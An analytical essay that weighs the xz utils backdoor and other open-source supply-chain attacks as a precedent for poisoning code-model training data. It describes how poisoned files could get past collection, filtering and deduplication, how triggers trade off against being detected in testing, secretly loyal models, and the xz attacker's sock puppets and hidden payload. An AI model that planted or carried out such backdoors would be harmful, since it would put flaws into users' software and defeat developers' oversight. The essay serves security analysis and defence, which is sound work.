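# Open-source supply-chain compromises as precedent for code-model poisoning

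## How software projects and code models come to rely on strangers' code

A software supply-chain compromise is an attack in which someone tampers with a program, or a component of one, that the victim already trusts and will install. Many of these components are open source, which means anyone may read the code, copy it and propose changes. Often only a handful of volunteers are in charge of them. The best-known recent case is xz utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. In 2024, an attacker planted hidden malicious code in it after more than two years of useful work on the project under a false name.

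Code models are language models that write, complete or change software, and they learn largely from the same public code that software projects depend on. A patient attacker could therefore target the training data instead of the software, planting material to change what a later model writes. Security researchers call this data poisoning. How useful past supply-chain attacks are as a guide to data poisoning depends on how code reaches software projects and training datasets, and on who reviews it along the way.

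### From a patch to an installed program

Suppose a volunteer notices that a small date library gives the wrong answer on 29 February. The library's code is kept in a repository, a store of files and the history of their changes, usually on a hosting site such as GitHub. The volunteer cannot change the repository directly, so she writes a correction, saves it as a commit (the unit in which the version-control program git records changes) and opens a pull request, a proposal to add the commit to the project. A maintainer, who has the right to accept changes to the project and publish its releases, decides whether to accept it.

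In an open-source project, somebody normally reads contributed code. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (Imtiaz and Williams, 2022) defines code review as a manual check of changes by a developer other than their author. A volunteer's patch meets that definition if the maintainer reads it with any care. The maintainer's own changes may go unreviewed, since a project with a single maintainer may have nobody else to read them.

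Once the maintainer has accepted the correction, it waits for a release. The maintainer bundles the current code into a numbered version and uploads it to a package registry, a public service such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python) from which developers download packaged software. The registry keeps its own copy of the code, and the upload can contain files that were never in the repository. Imtiaz and Williams compared registry and repository code for the latest ten updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries, and found at least one such file in 20.1% of the updates they analysed. Some of these files are innocent, such as those that a build program generates, but somebody who reads only the repository will miss them all. *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023) notes that developers now commonly download pre-built components from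 registries instead of source code.

The last step needs hardly any human attention. A program that uses the date library lists it as a dependency, which is software that the program needs and that an installer usually fetches automatically. The library's own dependencies are installed too, so a project can end up with hundreds. Standard advice is to keep all of them up to date, and developers often pull in new versions automatically and without a security review. Imtiaz and Williams doubt that reading every update first is practical with so many dependencies.

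So most of the checking has to happen upstream, and in 2022 much of it wasn't done there. Only 9.0% of the packages in the same sample had a review behind every change in the updates studied, leaving aside files with no counterpart in the repository. These figures are four years old and rely on the traces that reviews leave on GitHub, so a patch that a maintainer discussed only by email would count as unreviewed. Even allowing generously for that, updates to widely used packages routinely included code that only its author had read.

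### Three ways in

*Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (2022) lists 107 attack vectors. For code models, it matters whether the attacker earned a trusted position, stole one or had none, but most of the other differences between the vectors do not matter.

An attacker can slowly gain control of an open-source project by earning its maintainers' trust. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), a review of real malicious packages, points out that open-source projects depend on outside contributions, so an attacker can pose as a benign contributor and may eventually become a maintainer through social engineering, which means manipulating people instead of machines. Sometimes the attacker can get there faster by asking for a handover, the transfer of control over a project from one maintainer to another. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) describes how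 an attacker can show enthusiasm for a popular package that its owner has abandoned and offer to look after it. Code review offers little protection after a handover because the attacker now reviews the changes.

A quicker method is to steal a maintainer's password or break into the maintainer's computer, then publish a release under the maintainer's name. *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* ranked account takeover as the second most common attack vector. Requiring two people to approve every change helps here, as Imtiaz and Williams argue, because the thief has only one account, but somebody must also check that the release matches the approved code. The rule helps less against a patient attacker who also runs a sock puppet, a false identity that makes one actor look like several people.

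An attacker can also publish their own project, which may be malicious from the start or become malicious after it has gained users. Typosquatting, the most common attack vector in the 2023 ranking, is one example. The attacker registers a name that a hurried developer will mistake for that of a popular package. The attacker doesn't have to deceive a maintainer, but does have to get someone to install the package. Someone poisoning training data only needs a crawler to collect their file.

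### From a public file to a model's suggestion

The companies behind the leading models disclose very little about their training data, so most documented pipelines come from open projects. One of the fullest descriptions is of The Stack, a public dataset of source code for training models. Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open AI models and datasets, published *The Stack v3* in 2026. For this third version, a crawler visited 224 million GitHub repositories.

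**Collection.** The crawl ended on 7 August 2025 and took one snapshot of each repository, with no step equivalent to a maintainer accepting a patch. Copies of other people's repositories needed at least five stars (a star is a GitHub user's public bookmark), but original repositories needed none, and the sample entries on Hugging Face include beginners' exercises with zero stars. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), another openly documented project, required at least ten stars. That is not much of a barrier, because any GitHub user can star any repository and several online services sell stars, as Schuster, Song and colleagues pointed out in *You Autocomplete Me* (2020).

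Most filters for training data check the form of a file. The Stack v3 leaves out files with non-permissive licences, files with very long lines or too few letters, and program-generated files. It also replaces passwords, email addresses and names with placeholders. *Seed-Coder* (2025), ByteDance's paper on a small code model, describes a filter that also judges quality. The developers first removed duplicates and files with syntax errors, which cut the raw data by about 98%. They then had a language model score 222,066 sample files for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability, trained a smaller model to imitate the scores, and dropped roughly the worst tenth of the remaining files. Reusability includes freedom from logical errors, but security is not one of the four criteria, so tidy, well-commented code with a weak encryption setting should score well.

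Some developers do look for malicious code. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, ran an antivirus program over their data and removed 59,442 files out of 654 million, or 0.009%. The scan relied on signatures of known malware, so it could not detect examples that only teach a model a bad habit. The published steps for The Stack v3 include no such scan, and Hugging Face warns users that the dataset may contain malicious code.

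Public code contains many copies, so model developers usually deduplicate it by grouping near-identical files and keeping one from each group. The training version of The Stack v3 keeps the copy from the repository with the most stars, using the number of forks as the first tie-breaker. Pasting one file into a thousand repositories therefore yields only one training example, and a doctored copy of a popular file will normally be discarded in favor of the original. Deduplication is less of an obstacle to an attacker who has become a maintainer of the original.

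Deduplication can also keep an old version of a file in place of the current one. The Stack v3 collects no project history, so if maintainers removed malicious code before the crawl, its snapshot of that project doesn't contain the code. But newer training sets increasingly include history so that models can learn how code changes. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, ran a widely used deduplication script over every version of every file in a random sample of 306 repositories and in a smaller group of mature ones. The script kept the current version of only 40–52% of files, because it ignores dates when choosing which version to keep. Chopra studied ordinary edits and bug fixes, not attacks, but a pipeline of this kind could also select a malicious version that maintainers have since repaired. Sorting the versions newest first fixes most of the problem with almost no overhead.

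During pre-training, the model works through the surviving text and learns to predict each token (a word or a fragment of one) from those before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The training version of The Stack v3 holds about 4.9 trillion tokens. Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University's *GLM-5* (2026) describes a general model whose base training used 28.5 trillion tokens, including text from refreshed snapshots of the major code-hosting sites. A single source file might contribute a few thousand tokens. When training ends, all that remains of the file in the model is whatever small change it made to the weights, mixed with the changes from all the other text.

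Post-training turns a pre-trained model, which continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. Developers use public code again at this stage. For *Seed-Coder*, ByteDance took snippets from selected GitHub repositories and had language models write instructions and answers around them, which gave about 3 million training examples after filtering. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever earns a good score. *CodeMidas* (2026), from Xiaomi and three universities, turned 3,185 open-source codebases into 5,545 such tasks. *Change2Task* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from merged pull requests. It undoes an accepted change and has a coding agent, a model that works through a task with software tools, produce it again. Automated tests determine whether the attempt succeeded, but insecure code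 can pass them unless somebody wrote a test for that particular weakness.

Pull requests can also be training text. Lozhkov and colleagues included them, along with reviewers' comments, but kept only those that a project had approved or merged. This is a sensible quality filter, but it means that the maintainer approval a patient attacker tries to win also helps get code into the training data.

### Data poisoning, trigger and backdoor

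Suppose that a prankster publishes a set of small, working programs for librarians. Each begins with a comment that mentions the Larkspur Library, an invented institution, and ends by printing "Have a biscuit". A developer collects the programs along with millions of other files and trains a code model on them. Months later, a librarian at Larkspur asks the model for a program that lists overdue books and mentions the library by name in the request. The program works, but it also prints "Have a biscuit" at the end. A librarian at any other library gets the same program without that line.

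Publishing the files was data poisoning, which means placing material in training data to change what a model later does. The library's name is the trigger, the input that activates the planted behaviour. The backdoor is the model's learned association between the name and the biscuit, which affects its output only when the name appears. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) stress in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* that such a model otherwise behaves like a clean one, so an ordinary evaluation finds nothing wrong because it won't mention Larkspur. Poisoning does not strictly need a trigger. If the prankster had left the library's name out of the files, the model might have offered biscuits to everyone, and somebody would have noticed the poisoning sooner.

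*Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes poisoning, which leaves the user's input unchanged, from adversarial attacks, in which the attacker alters the input to a finished model. Schuster and colleagues observe that an attacker who cannot control what victims type must choose a trigger they will type anyway, such as the line where a programmer chooses an encryption mode. The same researchers also distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the weights directly, for instance by controlling the server on which the model trains. Model poisoning requires access to the model or its supply chain, while data poisoning requires a public repository and some luck.

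An outside attacker needs considerable luck to get poisoned files into a code model's training set. Researchers have planted backdoors in code models in the laboratory, but they usually put the poisoned files into the training set themselves. Wang and colleagues describe two ways an attacker could do it through repositories: contribute poisoned code to popular projects, or publish it in their own repository and inflate its popularity. They say that both methods are resource-intensive and that neither guarantees anyone will collect the poisoned code.

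### What has to happen before anyone is harmed

A malicious package is a program. When the victim installs or runs it, it executes with whatever access the victim's machine allows. The attacker chose its exact instructions and could test them beforehand.

A poisoned file may never run. It has to survive collection, filtering and deduplication, then shift a model's weights enough to matter among trillions of other tokens. Later training must not undo the shift. Then someone has to use the model in the situation the attacker intended, the model has to write the harmful code, and the user has to accept the suggestion and run it. The attacker controls none of these steps directly and will probably not learn which one failed. The attacker also has to wait. A file on GitHub in August 2025 could reach a model through The Stack v3 only after the dataset came out the following year.

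But poisoning is harder to trace and remove in a code model than in a software package. Schuster and colleagues thought a rogue developer would struggle to get a backdoor into production code, because each line is commonly attributed to a particular developer and reviewed, whereas nobody usually tracks the history of a model's weights. Given the review figures from 2022, their view of production code looks optimistic, but their point about weights is harder to dispute. When somebody finds a malicious package, the registry can withdraw it and investigators can read the code to work out what it did, but deleting a poisoned file from GitHub doesn't change a model that has already learned from it.

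## Two readings of the precedent

There are two ways to read xz as a precedent for code models. On the alarming reading, someone as patient as the xz attacker will sooner or later try to poison a model that helps write thousands of programs. On the sceptical reading, the attacker worked for more than two years to get secret access to a large share of the world's servers, and hardly anyone would work that long for the chance that a model might one day suggest bad code.

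In *Attacks from Wonderland*, Magill (2024) directly connected the xz backdoor with model poisoning. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) discuss in much more detail who would tamper with a model and why, but they mostly cite acts of state sabotage as precedents. Nobody appears to have argued the sceptical side about xz specifically, so the sceptical case has to draw on wider work about how attackers treat machine-learning systems, some of which predates the backdoor's discovery.

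### Thompson's compiler

Magill, a vice-president at the software supply-chain company Sonatype, traces the idea behind the xz backdoor to Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system. Thompson described it in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust".

Thompson's lecture describes an attack on compilers, which translate the source code people write into binary code that machines run and people can barely read. Programmers usually write a language's compiler in that same language, so they need the old compiler's binary to build the new one. Thompson showed how to doctor that binary so that it recognises two programs. When it compiles the login program, it adds a way past the password check. When it compiles a new version of the compiler, it adds both tricks to the new binary. It translates everything else correctly. The attacker can then delete the tricks from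 the source code, because the doctored binary will still add them to each new compiler binary. Somebody who reads every line of source code for the login program and the compiler will find nothing wrong.

Thompson said the attack would work on "any program-handling program", such as an assembler or a loader. Magill adds code models to the list. An attacker would insert the backdoor during training instead of compilation, and it would sit in the weights, which Magill considers as inscrutable as a binary. The damage would come one step earlier than in Thompson's version, because the model would write faulty source code for an uncompromised compiler to translate. The xz attack fits the pattern too, since it also relied on binary files that people had to trust but couldn't properly read. Magill offered all this as a possibility, and in 2024 described model poisoning as something people had written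 and speculated about.

The comparison with Thompson's compiler is convincing about where the backdoor hides, but less convincing about what happens next. Thompson's compiler conceals the damage as well as the backdoor, because the source code stays clean. A poisoned code model puts its flaws into source code, where a reviewer or scanning tool can examine them, so the flaws have to pass for ordinary mistakes. Thompson's compiler also copies its backdoor into every successor, and a code model has no built-in way to do that. The nearest equivalent is synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. In an earlier post on AI integrity, Banerjee suggests that a poisoned agent could pass on a backdoor through the synthetic data it writes for later models, but lists this among ideas not yet fully tested.

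### Why the precedent might carry over

By the integrity of an AI system, Banerjee and Aarne mean that nobody has made secret or unauthorised changes that could affect its behaviour. They think it gets far less attention than confidentiality, which includes keeping thieves away from a model's weights. Combined with Magill's comparison, their report supports an argument with four premises:

1. Capable attackers, above all states, will accept years of delay to get into a valuable position.
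2. Anyone can publish code that may end up in training data, without breaking into anything.
3. A backdoor is harder to find in a model's weights than in source code.
4. One poisoned model can put flaws into a great many programs.

If all four hold, an attacker with the patience for xz has at least as much reason to go after training data.

States come first on Banerjee and Aarne's list of likely attackers because they have money, skilled staff and a record of sabotage. One well-known case is Stuxnet, malware that destroyed Iranian centrifuges by subtly changing how they ran while showing their operators normal readings. Banerjee admits in an earlier post that few examples of states sabotaging one another's technology are public, and suggests that the most successful operations stay secret. That may be true, but unknown operations can't be used as evidence of a record of sabotage. Stuxnet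 also targeted a particular set of machines, which makes it a better parallel for xz than for poisoned training data.

The report largely rules out ordinary criminals, who can earn more from ransomware or stolen data with less technical effort. That leaves states, company insiders, terrorist groups, and AI systems that develop their own goals. Even a state has to consider the diplomatic consequences of getting caught.

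The premise about open contribution is easier to support, since there are few barriers to publishing a repository, as *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) points out. An attacker could also alter an entire public dataset and redistribute it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, similarly says that anyone can write online text that might end up in a training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) concludes that text injected by third parties can get into training data on a practical scale. Attackers might also learn from open developers, who publish their data sources and filtering tools, though the same paper leaves open how much that information would help.

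Banerjee and Aarne call poisoning from outside relatively easy to carry out, but in their opening scenario, set in 2028, the attackers don't rely on it alone. Chinese intelligence officers trick employees of a leading AI company into giving up their credentials, use this access to work out how the company filters its data, and then flood public repositories with files that will pass the filters. Anyone could upload files to a public repository, but very few attackers could manage the break-in that comes first. Banerjee and Aarne also expect poisoning to succeed more often in post-training, where most of the data is private and an attacker usually needs an insider.

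The premise about inspection rests on how hard it is to trace anything in a model's weights. Some of the strongest evidence for it concerns secret loyalties, hidden tendencies to serve a particular person, company or state. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already train such loyalties into open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and get them past black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only the model's answers. But those researchers control the training, which an outsider with a GitHub account does not.

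Banerjee also describes a way to search for a backdoor without reading the weights. A developer with a tamper-proof copy of the training data could feed all of it back through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. If the trigger is in the data, this should expose the trigger and what it does. It would be expensive, and the developer might need to know what sort of misbehaviour to look for.

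The scenario is so alarming because it assumes that a handful of coding agents write nearly all new code at the top American technology companies, so attackers who subvert one agent don't have to break into thousands of projects separately. The poisoned agent adds subtle bugs when it recognises American software, but rarely enough that they look like the usual mistakes in AI-written code. Nobody notices for nine months, and by then nobody can tell which code is safe.

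Banerjee doubts that this would work. A backdoor that responds to all American code would go off so often that somebody would probably notice during testing. A more obscure trigger, such as an unusual variable name, is easier to hide but affects only code that contains it.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose testers give a model 10,000 ordinary coding tasks. They are almost certain to set off a trigger that appears in one task in a thousand, but have only about a 1% chance of setting off one that appears in one task in a million. If the model went on to handle a billion tasks, the rarer trigger would still appear about a thousand times, so it could still be useful to an attacker. But the attacker wouldn't know where those thousand pieces of code were, and many would probably be in programs of no interest.

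Banerjee's solution is to plant the trigger in codebases the attackers have already penetrated. A strange variable name is less likely to alarm a reviewer than a security hole is. But attackers who can edit a target's code can harm it in other ways, and the backdoor reaches only those codebases. It is hard for a poisoned model to be both as widespread and as well hidden as the argument requires.

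### Why it might not

The sceptical case also has four premises:

1. Attackers choose the cheapest method that is likely to achieve their aim.
2. Xz offered a known target and access that only the attacker could use.
3. Somebody who poisons public data cannot aim the attack, test it beforehand or withdraw it.
4. Developers filter what they train on.

On this view, the xz attacker spent two years on the attack because success would give them something valuable that they could control, and they would not have spent that time getting data into a training set.

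*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is the main source of evidence about attackers' choices. Gradients show how small changes to an input would change a model's output, and researchers often use them to construct inputs that fool the model. The paper found no evidence in a public database of AI incidents that anyone had done this in a real attack. It also examined data from a security company's phishing detector, which could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022 alone. Most of those pages looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the phishers had used decades-old tricks.

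Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a real attacker will take the route that requires less money and time, and complain that researchers seldom estimate either. They found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time. Leaving out people's time can make an attack look easier than it is. For example, in a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 attempts but was the last to submit its solution. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first.

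As recently as 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* reported a lack of concrete evidence that real attackers use gradients to evade intrusion detectors, citing Apruzzese and colleagues rather than conducting a new search.

Phishers' habits are weak evidence of what an intelligence agency would do to training data, because phishers want money quickly and were trying to get past a finished model. The xz backdoor does not refute the general rule that attackers choose the easiest method that works, since two years of work can still be the easiest way to get something that no quicker method offers. Poisoning would also need to be the easiest way to get something, and the people who warn about it have not yet said clearly what that would be.

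Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, are more direct. They measure a company's exposure to an attack as

risk = probability of the attack × cost if it happens

and put the probability of poisoning at about zero, even if the attacker knows everything about the model. They call poisoning "unrealistic" for attackers with partial or minimal knowledge and "impractical" for those with full knowledge. An attacker who has to change a lot of data, they add, would probably do better to spend the effort elsewhere.

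The probability is their judgment, as they say, and the expected loss is sensitive to it. They also rate the cost of a successful poisoning as large. A one-in-100,000 chance of losing $10 billion is an expected loss of $100,000, so "about zero" doesn't settle much when the possible loss is enormous. They are also writing about the average company, and a developer whose model writes code for thousands of other companies is not average. They say that an attack impractical in general may be a realistic concern for a particular actor.

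They looked for real cases and found no example of poisoning by an attacker with partial or minimal knowledge of the model. But they excluded attacks that relied on human effort alone, such as the one in which Twitter users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to produce racist posts. The same exclusion might apply to a patient attacker who published handwritten repositories.

The sceptics' best point is probably that poisoning a model gives an attacker less control than the xz backdoor would have. If the xz attack had succeeded, the attacker would have known which systems had the backdoor and could have kept other people out of it. Someone who poisons a model to suggest a weak encryption setting has to find the weakness in strangers' programs, and a rival might find it first. The objection is weaker if the model recommends something the attacker controls, such as a particular dependency, because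 the attacker can then decide what each victim receives.

Banerjee and Aarne concede much of the premise about control. They describe poisoning from outside as a "spray and pray" operation because many of the steps between a public file and a model are outside the attacker's control. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) similarly finds that most studies assume, without justification, that the attacker can get at the data. It also finds that uncertainty grows over the several stages of training. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) calls poisoning inflexible because the attacker cannot change the behaviour once the data is in. It proposes instead to make a model write vulnerable code through a compromised browser or user account. The paper is promoting its own attack, but it does illustrate the sceptics' point that there are other ways to get bad code out of a model.

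Testing is less of a problem for the attacker than the premise suggests. An attacker could rehearse by training a small model on poisoned data, especially if the target's developer publishes its methods. After the real model is released, the attacker can enter the trigger and check whether it works. If that test fails, it is too late to fix the attack on that model, and the next training run may be months or years away.

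The filtering premise is harder to judge because most leading developers keep their filters secret. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a 2023 survey by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues of 271 people who worked with AI in industry, found that 71.6% gave outsiders no access to their training data. The paper compared these answers with an earlier review of research, in which 13 of 16 poisoning papers assumed an attacker who could change 10–30% of the training data, which was rare among the companies surveyed. It concluded that research is often "too generous with the attacker".

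But closing off a dataset doesn't protect it if the contents come from public sources. About 17% of respondents whose training data was inaccessible took more than half of it from public sources. Code-model developers are much more like that minority than like a hospital with its own patient records. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) also suggests that the share of data an attacker controls may matter less than older papers assumed.

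Banerjee and Aarne use that finding to argue that even an excellent filter may not be enough. They start with 250 poisoned documents, or about 287,000 tokens, and imagine a model that trains on 100 trillion. If the filter catches 99.9% of the poison, one document in a thousand gets through, so the attacker has to publish a thousand times as much:

287,000 ÷ 0.001 = 287 million tokens

That is only 0.00029% of the training data, but it is 250,000 documents, and each must be different enough to survive deduplication. If the filter caught 99% of poisoned documents, the attacker would need 25,000.

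The calculation also assumes that each document passes or fails the filter independently. But a filter applies the same rules to every file, so documents built to one design are likely to pass or fail together. An attacker might get nearly everything through or nothing, depending on whether they know the rules. This would explain why the scenario's attackers steal the filter first. It also makes secrecy about filters valuable, which is awkward for open projects that publish theirs so that other researchers can check the work.

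### What the two sides disagree about

Both readings accept that someone could, in principle, poison a code model. They disagree on six questions, most of which depend on evidence about real attackers.

1. **Will attackers wait for an uncertain result?** The xz attacker could see progress along the way, as the maintainer accepted patches and handed over responsibilities. A poisoner may see none until a model comes out. If most attackers who take over software projects act within weeks, xz looks like an exception even among attacks with a much surer reward.

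2. **Does a poisoner need anyone's trust?** If a new account with no history is enough, poisoning may be easy, but xz then says little about it, because the attacker has no need for two years of good behaviour. Trust matters more if developers favour established projects, or if the attacker has to get inside the company's supply of data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* notes that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. That would be a closer parallel to xz than a flood of anonymous repositories.

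3. **How likely is discovery, and how soon?** Secrecy is worth more if malicious software usually survives for years and a poisoned model would survive even longer. In a later post, Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, argues that defenders have some advantages. One is that different companies' models are unlikely to share a secret loyalty, so one company's model can check another's. That helps less against public poisoning, since the same GitHub file might reach several companies.

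4. **What would the attacker get for the effort?** The answer depends on how reliably planted code changes a model, whether later training removes the change, and how often the resulting flaws land somewhere useful. A backdoor that works in a laboratory but affects nobody the attacker cares about would be a poor return on two years' work.

5. **Has anyone tried?** Banerjee and Aarne say that attacks on AI integrity are already happening, and cite a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public repositories that DeepSeek used for training. Raff and colleagues couldn't find a malicious real-world case of the kind they were looking for. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an attack, because a prank, a protest and an accident can all put harmful text in front of a crawler.

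6. **Does AI make patience cheaper?** Much of the objection from cost assumes that people have to do the work. Banerjee and Aarne think AI tools could let many moderately skilled attackers do what once took a state's resources. Coding agents could write useful patches for years, run several sock puppets at once and produce thousands of distinct repositories. They could also review far more code than volunteers ever have, so the effect on cost depends on who uses them better.

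## The xz utils backdoor: more than two years of preparation

On 29 October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the xz utils mailing list a patch that added a small file telling text editors how to format the project's code. On 23 February 2024, the same account added the files for a backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on a large share of the world's Linux servers without logging in. Five weeks later, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed it in a message to a security mailing list, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024).

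The standard chronology is Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), which Cox, a Google researcher, put together within a week of the discovery. Counting from its dates gives these intervals:

| Date | Event | Days since first patch |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first patch | 0 |
| 7 February 2022 | The maintainer, Lasse Collin, merges a first commit from Jia Tan | 101 |
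| 22 April 2022 | "Jigar Kumar" starts complaining about slow progress | 175 |
| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan merges changes directly, so must have commit rights | 427 |
| 18 March 2023 | Jia Tan builds a release for the first time | 505 |
| 22 June 2023 | "Hans Jansen" sends code that the backdoor later relies on | 601 |
| 23 February 2024 | Jia Tan adds the backdoor files | 847 |
| 24 February 2024 | Jia Tan publishes version 5.6.0 with the backdoor | 848 |
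| 28 March 2024 | Freund reports the backdoor privately | 881 |

Preparation therefore took 847 days, and for the last 420 of them Jia Tan could change the project without asking anyone. It took 33 days to discover the backdoor.

Other accounts give slightly different figures. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, put the attacker's activity at 2.6 years, but their own start and end dates are 881 days apart, or about 2.4 years. *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, on Kaspersky's Securelist site, dates the first patch to September 2021 in one passage and to October in another. It also dates Jia Tan's GitHub account to 26 January 2021. If the attacker opened the account with an attack like this in mind, the preparation took just over three years. A change the account made in 2021 to libarchive, a different project, also came under suspicion later, according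 to Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor*.

### How a stranger became a maintainer

Collin had designed the .xz file format with others between 2005 and 2008, and he still maintained the software as an unpaid hobby. By late 2021, the project had little activity. The Jia Tan account helped by sending more small patches and reviewing other people's code. Przymus and Durieux think the reviews were reasonably good, even when the code was complicated.

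In April 2022 Jigar Kumar, a newcomer to the mailing list, began to complain that one of Jia Tan's patches had still not been accepted. Collin had already accepted four other patches from Jia Tan. On 19 May another newcomer, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised the same day, admitted he couldn't keep up, and said that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future.

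The complaints then got nastier. Kumar wrote in June that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer, and that the current one had lost interest. Collin replied that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems, among other things, had limited his ability to care. Ens said he was sorry to hear it but that "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin give up maintaining either the C version or the Java version. The next day Kumar asked why Jia Tan couldn't simply commit the waiting patch. By 29 June Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

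Kumar and Ens were probably sock puppets, though nobody has proved it. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs's observation that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* found that, for the users with Proton Mail accounts, the encryption keys dated from the day of their first message or a few days before it. This suggests the accounts were new, but Proton Mail users can generate new keys for old accounts. Securelist noticed similar spelling and grammar mistakes in the messages of Kumar, Ens and Jia Tan. Przymus and Durieux looked for evidence connecting the accounts and found no direct links.

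It is harder to tell how much the pressure achieved, because much of the communication between Collin and Jia Tan was off the public list. Cox thinks it worked, and Collin did share control within months. But Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan on the day Ens appeared, before the worst of the messages. He badly needed help, and Jia Tan had been giving it for half a year, so he might well have shared control anyway, only later.

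Jia Tan took control of the project gradually. In October 2022 Jia Tan joined the project's organisation on GitHub, and in November bug reports began going to an address that reached both maintainers. At the end of December Jia Tan merged a batch of changes directly. Collin built his last release before the attack in January 2023, and Jia Tan built the next one in March. Two days later, Jia Tan arranged to receive the reports from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically checks open-source software for bugs. In January 2024 Jia Tan moved the project's web page to GitHub.

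In *xz backdoor*, a statement on the Tukaani project's website, Collin wrote that he alone controlled the main website and the original code server, and that Jia Tan had access only to what was on GitHub. These limits made no difference to the attack, because by then the official releases were on GitHub and Jia Tan was building and signing them.

### Two years of mostly honest work

Przymus and Durieux examined 1,020 commits, 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing-list messages to see how the attacker, Jia Tan, had spent the time. They found only eight malicious commits. Jia Tan mostly wrote code in 2022, took over maintenance in 2023, looking after translations, the build system and the automated tests, and returned to coding in early 2024 as the release approached. Across the whole period, documentation and translations made up more of the changed text than program code did. Jia Tan also answered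 users' questions and announced new versions, more actively than Collin did.

After the discovery, Collin had to check the rest of the commits. His notes on the project's website, Tukaani, go through them month by month and read like a review of any keen colleague with slightly uneven judgment. The most common entry is "OK", though in some others he sounds mildly exasperated. He cleaned up a test that leaked memory, reverted a change he disliked, and, because Jia Tan kept insisting, accepted some additions he thought useless. One well-meant fix from January 2023 introduced a fault that nobody corrected until November.

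Maintainers would therefore have had trouble spotting this attacker from the quality of the work. Przymus and Durieux say that the warning signs, such as the large amount of time Jia Tan put in, also fit an enthusiastic and skilled volunteer. Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, counted 24 pull requests that Jia Tan merged without anyone else reviewing them, beginning about ten months after the account's first contribution. Maintainers of small projects routinely merge code this way, though these merges look bad in hindsight.

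The malicious work may also have begun before February 2024. Collin identifies a commit from January as the first to prepare for the backdoor, and Przymus and Durieux date the first backdoor commit to 22 January, which would shorten the preparation time to 815 days. The work might even have started with Hans Jansen's patches in June 2023. They sped up a calculation using ifunc, a feature that lets a library choose between versions of a function as a program starts. Collin accepted them after some reworking. Cox says the change could have been innocent by itself. But it is very unlikely that Jansen was genuine, because he had no other presence online, contributed nothing else to xz, and came back in March 2024 to urge Debian, one of the main Linux distributions, to adopt the backdoored version.

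### From a compression library to the login service

The attacker wanted to get into sshd, the part of a program called OpenSSH that lets administrators log in to a machine from elsewhere. OpenSSH does not use xz. The connection between them exists only on some Linux distributions, the operating systems that people assemble from thousands of separate projects:

1. Debian, Fedora and several other distributions modify sshd so that it can notify systemd, the program that starts and stops services, once it is running.
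2. The modified sshd loads a systemd library in order to send the notification.
3. In early 2024 that library in turn loaded liblzma, the library at the heart of xz.
4. Any code in liblzma therefore ran inside sshd, with the same access to the machine.

Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS don't modify sshd in this way, so on those systems the backdoor had no route to the login service.

Once it was running inside sshd, the backdoor replaced a function that checks the keys people use to log in. The ifunc feature let it do this very early, before the system locked the table of function addresses. Whoever held one particular private key could then run commands on the server without logging in. Everyone else could log in as usual, but more slowly. The backdoor also seems to have checked for some debugging tools and stayed inactive when it found them.

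The attacker hid most of the malicious code in two files that looked like test data. Testing a compression library requires many damaged and unusual binary files to check that it handles them properly. According to a note in the xz repository, written long before Jia Tan arrived, many of the test files had been made by hand, and there was no better source code for them than the files themselves. A reviewer would therefore expect unreadable files there, and two more wouldn't stand out.

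The two files did nothing harmful until a script started the process of extracting the hidden code and building it into the library. The attacker put that script in the release archive, which distributions download to build their packages, but not in the public repository. The script added the backdoor only when somebody used the archive to build a Debian- or Red Hat-style package for 64-bit PC hardware. Freund thinks this restriction was partly meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

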